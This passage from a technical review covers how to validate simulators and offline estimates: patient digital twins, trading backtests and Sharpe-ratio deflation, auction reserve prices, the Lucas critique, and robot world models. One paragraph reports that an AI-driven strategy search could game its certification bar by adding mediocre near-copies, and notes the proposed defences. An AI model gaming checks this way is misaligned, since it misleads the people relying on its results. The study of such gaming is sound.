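| Sodium in blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Calcium in blood | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
| Glucose in blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
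| Carbon dioxide pressure in arteries | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
| Bicarbonate in blood | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |

For each measurement, the errors went in a consistent direction. For example, Pulse's chloride and skin temperature were too low, and its sodium and glucose were too high. Developers can act on this, and users can put less trust in those outputs. A less cautious method for computing the margins of error, which is only approximately valid, raised the number of rejections to 281.

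Some of the errors behind the rejections may arise because Pulse starts with a healthier or simply different patient, not because it gets the effects of treatment wrong. A user can set only seven characteristics at the start, including age, heart rate and blood pressure. Pulse starts the other ten recorded features, such as sodium and chloride, at default values. The resulting errors still count against the twin, because the definition requires the right outcomes for patients with those seven characteristics.

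The lack of rejections for heart rate and breathing rate does not show that Pulse simulates them well, because the bounds may have been too wide, or the records too few, to reveal an error. The results also apply only to the kind of patients in the data, and a change in the population could make a twin better or worse.

### When the closer match is the one refuted

Cornish and colleagues show that comparing simulated patients with recorded patients who received the same treatments can be a misleading alternative to the test. They plotted average bicarbonate for two combinations of patient group and treatment series. The test refuted the combination with the closer simulated and recorded averages at the first hour, but did not refute the one with the larger gap at any of the four hours. In another pair, the simulated and recorded glucose readings looked almost the same for both combinations,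 but the test rejected only one.

An invented example shows how a prediction close to the recorded rate can be wrong while a more distant one is still possible. Suppose 95% of one group received a treatment and 60% of those treated improved. If the whole group had been treated, between 57% and 62% would have improved, so a simulator that predicts 65% is wrong, although it is only 5 points from the recorded rate. In another group, 30% received the treatment and 60% of those treated improved. The bounds for this group are 18% and 88%. A prediction of 80% is still possible, although it is 20 points from the recorded rate, because the untreated 70% might have responded better than the patients doctors chose to treat.

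The prediction that the test didn't refute may be right or badly wrong, and the refuted one may be off by only 3 points. The test therefore identifies errors that no hidden factor could explain, but it doesn't rank simulators by accuracy.

A wrong simulator can even match the records better than a correct one. Cornish and colleagues imagine a fleet of cars in which hard braking works well with new brake pads but causes a skid with old ones. Drivers know the age of their pads and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the data don't include it. A simulator that assumes every car has new pads will therefore match the records of hard braking, while a correct simulator of the whole fleet will predict more skids than the records show.

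### A proposal for validating simulated outcomes

In April 2026, Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, proposed a more hopeful approach. A simulator would produce each person's outcome both with and without a treatment, and would then have to pass five levels of checks:

| Level | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulated outcomes match recorded ones overall, separately for treated and untreated people |
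| 1 | They also match within groups of similar people |
| 2 | The simulator predicts each person's observed outcome |
| 3 | Its treatment effects match those of a randomised trial or a credible substitute |
| 4 | Its conclusions hold up under stress tests, including cases where the true effect is zero |

Laudy claims that these checks can constrain estimates of averages, such as a treatment's effect on a whole population or a subgroup. They can't show how a person's outcome with treatment is related to that person's outcome without it. Oberst and Sontag filled this same gap with an assumption about luck. In one of Laudy's examples, the average outcome is 6 with treatment and 5 without, and both have a standard deviation of 2. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, about 87% of people benefit. If the correlation is −0.5, only 61% do. Every observable result is the same in both cases,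 so Laudy recommends reporting the whole range of possibilities.

The claim about averages assumes that a simulator that is accurate for one treatment is nearly as accurate for the other. Laudy calls this assumption transportability across arms and acknowledges that it can fail undetected.

Hidden confounding can also let an inaccurate simulator pass the checks. For the 1,000 patients with mild or severe illness, a simulator that repeats the recorded recovery rates of 68% and 32% would pass levels 0 and 1, although the treatment has no effect. It would also pass one of the checks Laudy suggests for transportability, which compares its accuracy for the two treatments. Laudy states that average effects "can be validated to arbitrary precision" through levels 0 to 3, but the theorem from Cornish and colleagues shows that this is impossible with hospital records alone. A randomised trial at level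 3 would expose the error, at least for the kind of patients in the trial. Laudy proposes the framework as a method and hasn't yet shown a simulator passing all of its levels for a real causal question.

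## Trading rules and auction prices: replaying past markets

A hospital record shows how a patient fared under one course of treatment and nothing about the alternatives. A price record is more complete, because a share's price on Tuesday appears in it whether or not a given trader owned the share on Monday. An analyst can therefore run a new trading rule over recorded prices and add up the profit it would have made. Traders call this a backtest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, describe one popular rule, which is to own a share whenever its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one. If a rule holds hₜ shares after trading on day t, and Pₜ is that day's price, then

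profit = Σₜ [ hₜ · (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) − cost of changing the holding from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ ]

The formula needs no importance weights and no outcome model. Overlap doesn't matter either, because the same price change gives the result of buying, selling or doing nothing.

All this assumes that the trader is too small to move prices, and that the record contains the prices the rule would have traded at. The second assumption can fail on fast cryptocurrency exchanges. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) points out that archives usually store prices at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, which don't line up with the moments when a live system decides. The record may then not show how a trade the system turned down would have turned out.

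### Replaying the live account

To check the replay engine on-policy, the analyst runs the live account's orders through it and compares the resulting profit with the profit on the broker's statement. A gap suggests that the engine uses the wrong fees, the wrong delay between decision and trade, or the wrong prices for filled orders.

Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) show in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* how large such faults can be, although they compared backtesting engines with each other and not with a live account. They ran 15 strategies through five engines, using the prices of 180 large US companies from 2020 to 2024. All five engines agreed exactly on the strategy with no trading costs. With costs, total returns differed by up to 3.7% between engines, and the largest differences came from strategies that replaced the whole portfolio every month.

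Some faults turned up before the main comparison. By default, the Backtrader engine divided the user's commission rate by 100, and it still produced a plausible profit curve. Another engine stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message, and Yin and colleagues left it out.

A live account can expose a wrong commission only to the extent that it trades. Suppose the broker charges 0.18% per trade and the engine charges a hundredth of that. An account that replaces its whole portfolio once a year sells everything and buys again, so the engine overstates its yearly return by about 0.36 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. For a candidate rule that replaces the portfolio every month, the same fault adds about 4.3 points. This is the covariance term again, since the engine is most wrong about the trades that the candidate makes more often.

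The check also can't detect a failure to model the trader's effect on prices. If the live account's orders pushed prices up, the recorded prices already include that effect, so an engine that ignores it will still reproduce the account's profit. The candidate's orders would have pushed prices at other times, and the recorded prices don't include those changes.

### The best of many worthless rules

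Suppose the engine is perfect and the trader is too small to move prices. The backtest then gives exactly what a rule would have earned last year, but the trader wants to know what it will earn next year. Some of last year's profit was luck, and a trader who tries many rules and keeps the best one tends to pick the luckiest.

The usual measure of a trading rule's performance is the Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, in yearly terms. If yearly returns have standard deviation σ, their average over y years has a standard error of σ/√y. Dividing by σ gives a standard error of about 1/√y for the Sharpe ratio. With one year of data, this is about 1, so a worthless rule, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, will show a ratio above 1 about one year in six. Recording returns daily instead of monthly hardly reduces this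 error.

For the best of N independent worthless rules, Bailey and colleagues give the approximate expected ratio on one year of data as

K(N) = (1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With y years of data, the expected best is K(N)/√y. The formula gives these values:

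| Independent worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio on one year of data | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

An on-policy check can't reveal this error, because the engine reports every rule's past profit correctly. The trader also picked the live rule before the year began, so its result for the year contains ordinary luck but none from selection. (Picking the best-scoring of many estimators on one log, as in the fashion case, carries a similar risk.)

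Testing only the best-performing rule on a later period that was set aside gives a fair estimate, but only once. If the result is disappointing and the trader tests another rule on the same period, that period becomes part of the search. Bailey and colleagues object that such a test does not account for how many rules the researcher tried, a number that published work seldom reports.

Fitting a rule's settings to past returns has a similar effect, even if the trader considers only one type of rule. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) calculates what fraction of the fitted Sharpe ratio remains on new data. This fraction is low when the true ratio is low and slowly approaches 100% as the true ratio rises.

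### Raising the bar

The remedy that Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose is to compare the winner with the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce. If V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios among all the rules tried, that bar is

B = √V · K(N)

If the best of 100 rules has a Sharpe ratio of 3 on one year of data, and V is 1, the ratio is only about half a standard error above the bar of 2.5, even though it is three standard errors above zero. The full method also adjusts the standard error for returns that don't follow a normal curve, such as small steady gains with an occasional huge loss.

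The correction requires a complete record of the search. *VST* (2026), a paper on trading signals discovered by AI agents, reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.71 and cautions that this is the median of the best 20 of 852 portfolios. It does not make the full correction because the records contain only each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, not the returns used to calculate it.

### How backtests have held up

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with at least six months of later results for 888 strategies developed on Quantopian, an online platform where members of the public wrote trading programs. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies that their developers had backtested more often, as expected if selection caused the gap.

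The 2.5% figure makes backtests look somewhat worse than they are, because the later results were noisy too. Over six months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 1, even knowing them exactly would explain only a third of the variation in six months of results, though that is still far more than 2.5%.

This noise affects average declines less. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 commercially promoted strategies and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live use, according to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). Selection may not explain the whole fall, because markets also change. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov retested 46 published predictors of the stock market and found that half lost money in the simplest strategy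 based on them. They attribute the decline partly to more varied market conditions over the past 20 years, as UCLA Anderson Review reports.

AI systems can now run such searches quickly and cheaply. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (November 2026) had language models propose a trading rule, backtest it and revise it based on the result, about 100 times per search. The models were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most searches used data on 453 US stocks, with rules developed on 2017 to 2021 and tested on 2022 to 2025. All 16 searches without a correction ended in a reported strategy. When a rule had to clear the bar B, which was updated after every trial, 36 of 37 searches ended with a report that nothing could be certified.

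On the later data, the 95% interval for every selected strategy included zero, whether or not the search used the bar. These intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large advantages. Gençay didn't include any rule known to work, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the bar would reject a good one.

Putting the bar inside the search makes it possible to game the bar. Adding a rule with an average score reduces the variance V and increases the count N. After 100 trials, one such rule lowers √V by about 0.5% but raises K(N) by only about 0.1%, so the bar falls. A search could therefore make its best rule look certifiable by adding mediocre near-copies. When Gençay added 30 of them to recorded searches, the bar fell by 0.18 in the median case. The proposed defences are a minimum value for V and a bar that cannot fall.

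The searches also tried fewer different ideas than the count suggests. By one measure, 100 candidates were equivalent to six to eight independent series of returns. With seven independent worthless rules, the best is expected to score about 1.4 on one year of data, compared with 2.5 for 100. Using the full count therefore makes the threshold stricter than necessary. Gençay still used the full count, because a threshold based on the effective number of candidates could be manipulated by producing more copies.

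### When bidders can respond

A small trader can take prices as given, but when a website that auctions advertising space changes its terms of sale, the bids may change too. One of those terms is the reserve price, the lowest price at which the site will sell. Raising it increases the payment on some sales and prevents others.

Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, replayed auctions from iPinYou, a Chinese advertising company, under 18 rules for raising the floor. For auction i, let bᵢ be the winning bid, pᵢ the payment and fᵢ the new floor. Let Dᵢ be 1 if the ad space sold under the old floor and 0 if it didn't. The replayed revenue per auction is

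V = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ · 1{bᵢ ≥ fᵢ} · max(pᵢ, fᵢ)

where 1{bᵢ ≥ fᵢ} equals 1 if the bid still meets the floor and 0 otherwise. Suppose the winning bid was 150, the payment was 60 and the old floor was 20. With a floor of 100, the sale still goes through and the payment rises to 100. With a floor of 160, the replay counts the space as unsold.

This replay automatically passes an on-policy check. Under the old floors, every recorded sale still clears at the same price, so V equals the recorded revenue no matter how strongly bidders would react to new floors.

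The best rule in the replay raised the floor to the 75th percentile of past floors, but only if the winning bid was at least 100 above the old floor. Across 53 million auction opportunities in one week, it increased revenue by 47.7% without losing a sale. Shekhar and Howard then replayed the same rule, unchanged, on a later season of 10.6 million opportunities, where revenue rose by 43.9% overall and by at least 40% on each of nine days. They also computed a doubly robust estimate, whose cautious lower figure was 45.8%.

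The later season is useful evidence against selection, because nobody chose the rule using those records, but it doesn't show how bidders would react to the new rule, since they were still bidding under the old floors. The doubly robust estimate doesn't show this either, because no real bidder ever faced the new rule. Shekhar and Howard simulated a deployed policy with known action probabilities because the public logs contain none.

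The winning rule also gives bidders an obvious reason to bid less, because the floor depends on the bid itself. Take the bidder who offered 150 when the old floor was 20, and suppose the 75th percentile is 100. The bid is 130 above the old floor, so the rule raises the floor and the bidder pays 100. A bid of 119 would be only 99 above the old floor and would avoid the increase. If the original payment of 60 was the second-highest bid, the lower bid would still win, the bidder would pay 60 as before, and the site would lose its entire gain on that sale.

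Shekhar and Howard calculate how much revenue the site could lose to such responses before the rule stopped being worthwhile. If responses remove a share ρ of the replayed revenue, the rule breaks even when 1.477 · (1 − ρ) = 1, or ρ = 32.3%. This figure makes the assumption easier to judge, but we can't tell from the logs whether the real loss would be 5% or 50%.

For this reason they recommend a live test rather than an immediate launch. Five simpler decision procedures, each using only part of the offline evidence, selected the same rule and would have led to its launch without a test. The proposed test would begin by recording what the new floors would be, without applying them, for one to two weeks. The site would then alternate hourly between the old and new floors for two to four weeks. But if bidders adjust slowly, their lower bids under the new floors would carry over into the hours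 with the old floors, reducing revenue there too and making the new floors look better than they are.

### Lucas's argument, and a way to test the reply

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976, about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. People decide what to do partly by considering the policy they live under and expect to continue. A relation between, say, income and spending therefore depends on that policy, and may change when the government adopts another. In the notation used here, the expected outcome E[y | x, a] has a hidden third ingredient, the policy itself:

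E[y | x, a, policy in force]

A log from one policy contains only one value of that ingredient.

Suppose past tax cuts were permanent and households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar. A model fitted to those years would predict that a one-off rebate of $1,000 would raise spending by $900. But households that know the money won't come again may save most of it and spend only $200. The model could reproduce past spending perfectly and still be wrong about the rebate by $700 per household. Lucas accepted that the leading models of the time made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this success had no bearing on whether they could predict the effects of a new policy.

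One alternative is to model something more stable than behaviour. Economists who build structural models estimate people's preferences and constraints, then predict what they would choose under new rules. In an auction, for example, a bidder may change their bid when the price floor changes, even though the ad is worth the same to them. The analyst would infer the ad's value to each bidder from past bids, then calculate the best bids under the new floor. This method replaces the assumption of fixed bids with assumptions about what bidders want and how well they pursue it, which may also be wrong. An analyst can test these assumptions by fitting the model without data from a real policy change, then checking how well it predicts the effects of that change.

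Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this in 2006 with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. The government had introduced it first in randomly selected villages, so the other villages provided a comparison. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only data from families that weren't receiving the subsidy. They then added the subsidy to the model and compared the predicted effects with those in the experiment.

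At first sight, data without a subsidy can't reveal how parents would respond to one. But children who go to school give up wages, and those wages vary. In a simplified version of the problem, let a family have income Y apart from the child's earnings, and let the child's wage be W. With a subsidy S, the family has Y + W if the child works and Y + S if the child attends school. A family without the subsidy whose income is Y + S and whose child could earn W − S faces exactly the same two amounts:

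(Y + S) + (W − S) = Y + W if the child works, and Y + S if the child attends school

If Y is 1,000 pesos, W is 200 and S is 150, the analyst can look at how unsubsidised families choose when their income is 1,150 and the child's wage is 50. This works only if the data include such families, they have similar preferences, and parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso. The last condition would fail if, for example, the programme also persuaded parents that education mattered more than they had thought.

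The predicted effects matched the experimental ones reasonably well. This is much stronger evidence than a match with the unsubsidised villages alone, because the model predicted how families would respond to a policy missing from the data used to fit it. But the experimental results already existed when Todd and Wolpin built the model, so the test also depends on them not having adjusted it until the predictions matched.

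Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of subsidies that nobody had tried. It predicted that the government could increase schooling further at a similar cost by ending payments for the lower grades, which most children attended anyway, and raising them for the higher grades. The experiment supports this prediction only indirectly, because it tested a single payment schedule. A model can accurately predict how families respond to that schedule and still predict poorly how parents of older children would respond to larger payments.

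## Robots: testing policies inside learned world models

Todd and Wolpin could predict how families would respond to a new subsidy because they had a theory of what parents want. Robot engineers have no such simple theory of how a towel folds or a carrot slips out of a gripper, so many of them now train models to learn the physics from video. A robot policy takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and chooses movements of the arm and gripper. Testing a policy on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 test runs of a policy called OpenVLA.

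The world model in this field is usually a video generator that takes recent images and the robot's next movements and produces the images that should follow. Scoring a policy in it works like this:

1. Take the first camera image of a real episode that the model wasn't trained on.
2. Show it to the policy, which chooses the next movements.
3. Give those movements to the world model, which generates the next images.
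4. Show the generated images to the policy, and repeat until the task ends.
5. Judge from the video whether the robot succeeded, and average over many starting images.

The judge is a person or an AI model that can interpret video. Ma and colleagues trained a model to rate videos from 0 to 3 for outcome and visual quality, and its ratings matched people's on 88% of more than 5,000 videos. Any bias in the judge also biases the estimate.

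### From one step to many

The easiest way to test a world model is to give it recorded images and movements and compare the images it generates next with what the camera recorded. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) explains why this test is too easy. Its starting model, Ctrl-World, generates five images at a time from the previous six. Those six are always real in training, but in a simulated run they are soon the model's own output, and any flaw in them affects the next five. In runs of about 11 seconds, a cup could dissolve into a shapeless texture.

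Ma and colleagues saw the same problem over 40 seconds. Several general-purpose video generators started plausibly but then failed to keep objects and the camera's viewpoint consistent. Some measures of image quality were also misleading. Background stability, for example, is very high when nothing in a video moves, and models that scored higher on it tended to get lower human ratings as policy evaluators (a correlation of −0.45).

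Another common test replays the movements from a policy's real run inside the world model. Errors now build up in the images, but they can't affect the policy, because its movements are already fixed. In a closed-loop run, where the policy sees the generated images, a cup drawn 2 cm too far left makes the arm reach too far left. *WALL-SS* (2026) argues that replay therefore can't settle whether a world model can evaluate policies. Replay also needs movements from a real run, so it can't score a policy that has never run on a robot.

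### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits how much one-step errors can distort a policy's estimated value. Let P(· | s, a) be the real probabilities of the next state after movement a in state s, and P̂(· | s, a) the model's. Let e(s, a) be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. For a task that ends in success (1) or failure (0) after H steps, and a judge who makes no mistakes,

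|V̂(c) − V(c)| ≤ Σₜ E_c[e(sₜ, aₜ)] = H · ε_c

E_c is an average over the states and movements that the candidate policy reaches in the real world, and ε_c is the average one-step error there.

To prove this, let V̂ₜ(s) be the chance of success if the robot is in state s at step t and the rest of the run takes place in the model. If the model takes over at the start, the chance of success is V̂(c). If it never takes over, the chance is V(c). The gap between them is the sum of the changes from handing over one step later each time:

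V̂(c) − V(c) = Σₜ E_c[ average of V̂ₜ₊₁ under P̂ − average of V̂ₜ₊₁ under P ]

Since V̂ₜ₊₁ lies between 0 and 1, its two averages can't differ by more than e(sₜ, aₜ). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same argument to prove a version for discounted outcomes. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds the judge's error to the bound and caps the simulation part at 1.

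When outcomes arrive at every step, an error in one predicted step can make all the later ones wrong. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the bound on the estimate's error then grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the classic bound can be far too pessimistic, because it keeps adding errors in probability even after their sum exceeds 1.

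The lemma requires the one-step error to be small in the states that the candidate reaches, either in the real world or in the model, depending on the version. A small error on recorded data doesn't guarantee either. Suppose human operators recorded the data by steering the arm, and in 2% of episodes they closed the gripper off-centre and the object stayed on the table. Each episode has 20 steps, and the robot gets one attempt at the grasp, which takes one step. The world model predicts that the object rises with the gripper after every grasp, and it gets everything else right. The candidate grasps off-centre in 40% of episodes.

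| | Human operators | Candidate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Off-centre grasps | 2% | 40% |
| Average one-step error | 0.02/20 = 0.001 | 0.40/20 = 0.02 |
| Real success rate | 98% | 60% |
| Success rate in the world model | 100% | 100% |
| Error in the success rate | 2 points | 40 points |

Using the recorded error of 0.001 in the formula gives an apparent error limit of 20 × 0.001, or 2 points, for the estimate. The candidate's estimate is 40 points too high, and 38 of those points come from the covariance term described earlier. The survey gives a version of the lemma that uses the error on recorded data, but it adds a term for how much the candidate's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data.

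Small errors can also compound when the policy stays the same. If a model has a 0.5% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the run, about 39% of 100-step runs will be ruined.

The lemma can't certify a video model in practice. If the model gets the wood grain of the table slightly wrong, the generated image differs from every image the camera could have taken. This makes e close to 1, even though the grain has no effect on the grasp.

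### Measuring agreement across policies

Researchers therefore run several policies both in the model and on a robot (or in a conventional physics simulator) and compare the success rates. Let sᵢ be policy i's real success rate and ŝᵢ its rate in the model, for K policies. The usual measures are the correlation between the two sets of rates, the average error |ŝᵢ − sᵢ|, and the mean maximum rank violation:

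MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| · 1{the model and reality disagree on whether i beats j}

For each policy, this metric takes the worst ordering mistake, measured by the real gap between the two policies, and then averages these gaps across policies. Swapping two policies that are 30 points apart therefore counts much more than swapping two that are 1 point apart.

A model can score well on correlation and still estimate success rates badly, because correlation is unaffected by any error that fits a straight line. In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, but the fitted line gives about 19% for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a comparison model that had a correlation of 0.91 but rated the three best of eight policies 12 to 18 points too low, which is a serious fault if the aim is to find the best one.

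A low average error can be just as misleading when success is rare. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed 105 episodes from seven policies, and the reported rates imply that only nine succeeded. One model reproduced none of those successes, yet its average error was only 7.6 points. Bardhan and colleagues compared two models with similar correlations (0.82 and 0.80) but different rank violations (0.006 and 0.053).

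### Eighteen policies, and six

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects, much of it unsupervised. One AI model proposed tasks from the camera image, and a robot policy attempted them, often clumsily. The recordings therefore contain many missed grasps, slips and collisions, which are scarce in human demonstrations. The team built 18 other policies of varying quality and ran each 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the model, in closed loop. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.88.

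Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, got closer agreement for six policies, each with 90 sessions matched to real ones. The correlation was 0.98, the average error was 2.4 points, and the rank violation was 0.002, which came from a single tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success. However, these sessions were replays in which the model received the first image and the movements from the real run. Those movements probably contain clues to the outcome. For example, when a robot misses a cup, its policy often reaches for it again, and the recorded movements include the second reach.

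Six policies is also a small sample. If they were independent draws from a larger population of policies, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.85 to nearly 1 for the correlation. For PlayWorld's 18 policies, the interval would be about 0.69 to 0.95. Policies that share an architecture or training data aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The correlation also depends directly on which policies are tested. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to how good a policy is. The correlation will be about 0.97 if the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but about 0.71 if that standard deviation is 5 points. The easiest way to get a high correlation is therefore to test policies that differ widely in skill but are otherwise similar, such as versions of one policy trained on different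 amounts of data. These tend to make the same mistakes at different rates, so a model that simulates those mistakes correctly will rank them well. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* were all of one type, with success rates from 29% to 85%.

Noise in the real success rates, by contrast, lowers the correlation. With 20 real runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect world model would have a correlation below 1. PlayWorld's correlation of 0.88 may therefore understate how good the model is for those 18 policies.

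### Invented successes

Yin and colleagues found that models trained on human data often showed successes that hadn't happened, which they call "hallucinated success". This happens in the gripper example, where a model that has rarely seen a failed grasp shows the object rising even when the grasp fails.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common such faults are. They shifted the gripper's final position in recorded movements, so that the robot might miss the object. No real video of the altered movements exists, but a viewer can still tell that a generated video is wrong if an object rises with a gripper that never touched it. Three annotators, who didn't know which model had made each video, checked 160 altered movements per model.

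Before any special training, 48% of DreamTrue's videos showed a faulty interaction between robot and object. Yet this version had the highest overall quality score of the six models compared on recorded movements, so a developer who tested only on those movements would have picked it.

The team then trained the model on altered movements. The reward came from a second model, which had learned to predict people's labels of visible defects in tens of thousands of generated videos. Faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%, and objects that vanished, duplicated or deformed fell from 32% to 3%. The score on recorded movements hardly changed (72.8 before and 72.5 after). A rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, had faulty interactions in 7.5% of its videos, too close to DreamTrue's 6% to tell which is better on this measure. The reward also measures only whether a video looks plausible, so it might miss an error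 such as an object staying on the table after a good grasp.

Li and colleagues also replayed 240 episodes from four policies in a physics simulator, of which 96 had succeeded and 144 had failed. Ctrl-World showed success in 26 of the failures and failure in 13 of the successes, so its overall success rate was 5.4 points too high. DreamTrue made 12 mistakes of the first kind and 11 of the second. Its overall rate was only 0.4 points too high, although it got 23 episodes wrong. (The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training on altered movements helped.)

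DreamTrue's small overall error depends on the mix of successes and failures. The model predicted success for 8.3% of real failures and failure for 11.5% of real successes, and these errors nearly cancel when the real success rate is 40%. At the same error rates, it would predict a success rate of about 16% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, and about 80% for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

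World models can also show false successes in closed-loop tests compared with runs on physical robots. *WALL-SS* matched 600 closed-loop runs in a world model with real runs. Of the 332 real runs that failed, 45 succeeded in the model.

### WorldFailBench: failing for the right reasons

A success rate doesn't show how a policy fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared failures in seven world models with failures in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, in closed loop. They also tested smaller sets of policies in another simulator and on a humanoid robot. Two experts labelled each failure as either planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, or execution, such as dropping the right one, and noted the stage at which the run went wrong.

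To find out how much disagreement comes from chance, they reran the policies in the simulator from the same starting scenes. Across policies, success rates in the two sets of simulator runs correlated at 0.94, and failure frequencies at each stage correlated at 0.90. The best world model for success rates, DW05, reached 0.60, but its correlation for failure stages was only 0.05. None of the seven world models got above 0.10 for failure stages. Their estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the rerun.

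One policy's attempts to arrange blocks by size show how a total can match while its parts do not:

| Where the run failed | Simulator | A2World | DreamDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the first block | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Grasping the small block | 66% | 20% | 6% |
| Moving it to the right | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Placing it | 16% | 44% | 46% |
| Later stages | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| All of these | 88% | 90% | 76% |

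A2World is only 2 points off in total, but its most common failure is in placing, while in the simulator it is in grasping the small block. An engineer who relied on A2World would work on the wrong problem. Its estimate for an improved policy would also be wrong, because a candidate that never failed to grasp the small block could gain up to 66 points in the simulator but only up to about 20 in A2World.

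Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict when a small change in a scene makes a policy fail. They looked for pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points, for instance because an object had moved slightly or turned. They kept 60 pairs in RoboTwin, remeasured the real change in success rate with fresh runs, and ran each world model ten times on both scenes. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, compared with 95% to 100% for rerunning the simulator.

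In 400 of 420 comparisons (95%), the world model underestimated the change. In one example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of the seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The choice of pairs explains part of the 95%, because a model can hardly overestimate a drop that is already close to 100 points, but it doesn't explain the errors in direction. A company that relied on such a model would probably think its robot could cope with more varied scenes than it can.

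The benchmark doesn't show whether a model that tracked success rates very closely would also place failures correctly, since none of the seven scored above 0.60. That score is an average of correlations within each task, which is a harder test than most. Ctrl-World scores 0.17 by this measure, compared with 0.33 in *ProWorld*, 0.80 in the test by Bardhan and colleagues and 0.86 in the one by Li and colleagues. The robots, policies and tasks differ between these tests, and Li and colleagues pooled results from several tasks. Pooling raises a model's score if it correctly predicts that one task is harder than another, even if it can't predict which policy is better at either.

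### A policy unlike those tested

A high correlation for one group of policies is weak evidence about a policy that moves differently or makes different mistakes. Stronger evidence would come from predicting the results of a new type of policy in closed loop, publishing the predictions, and only then running it on a robot. The comparison should report each policy's error, because an average can obscure a large one, and it should cover the types of failure and the effects of changing the scene. PlayWorld provides some of this evidence, because its new training data came from a single play policy and the 18 test policies were different. But all these policies worked with the same few objects in one laboratory, and Yin and colleagues describe going beyond a controlled laboratory as an open challenge.

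Candidate policies trained inside the world model are the hardest to judge, because training rewards behaviour that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Yin and colleagues trained policies this way in two models. Training in PlayWorld improved real success rates by up to 65%. In the model trained on demonstrations, the policy learned behaviour that succeeded in the model but failed on the real robot, and its real success rate fell.

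A few real runs of the candidate can correct the model's estimate. The engineer runs the candidate in the model many times, then runs it on the robot from n of the same starting scenes and adds the average difference:

V̂ = average simulated outcome + (1/n) Σᵢ (real outcomeᵢ − simulated outcomeᵢ)

As in the doubly robust estimator, the correction removes the model's average error, whatever its cause, as long as the n scenes are a random sample and the judge scores the real runs correctly. It also reduces the number of real runs needed if the model's outcomes usually agree with the real ones. In the 240 episodes that Li and colleagues replayed, the differences between the two had about 40% of the variance of the real outcomes, so 40 real runs would give about the same precision as 100 without the model. Agreement would probably be lower in closed loop, so the model would save fewer runs. The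 candidate policy also has to be safe enough to run on a real robot.

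## Language models scored from logged answers

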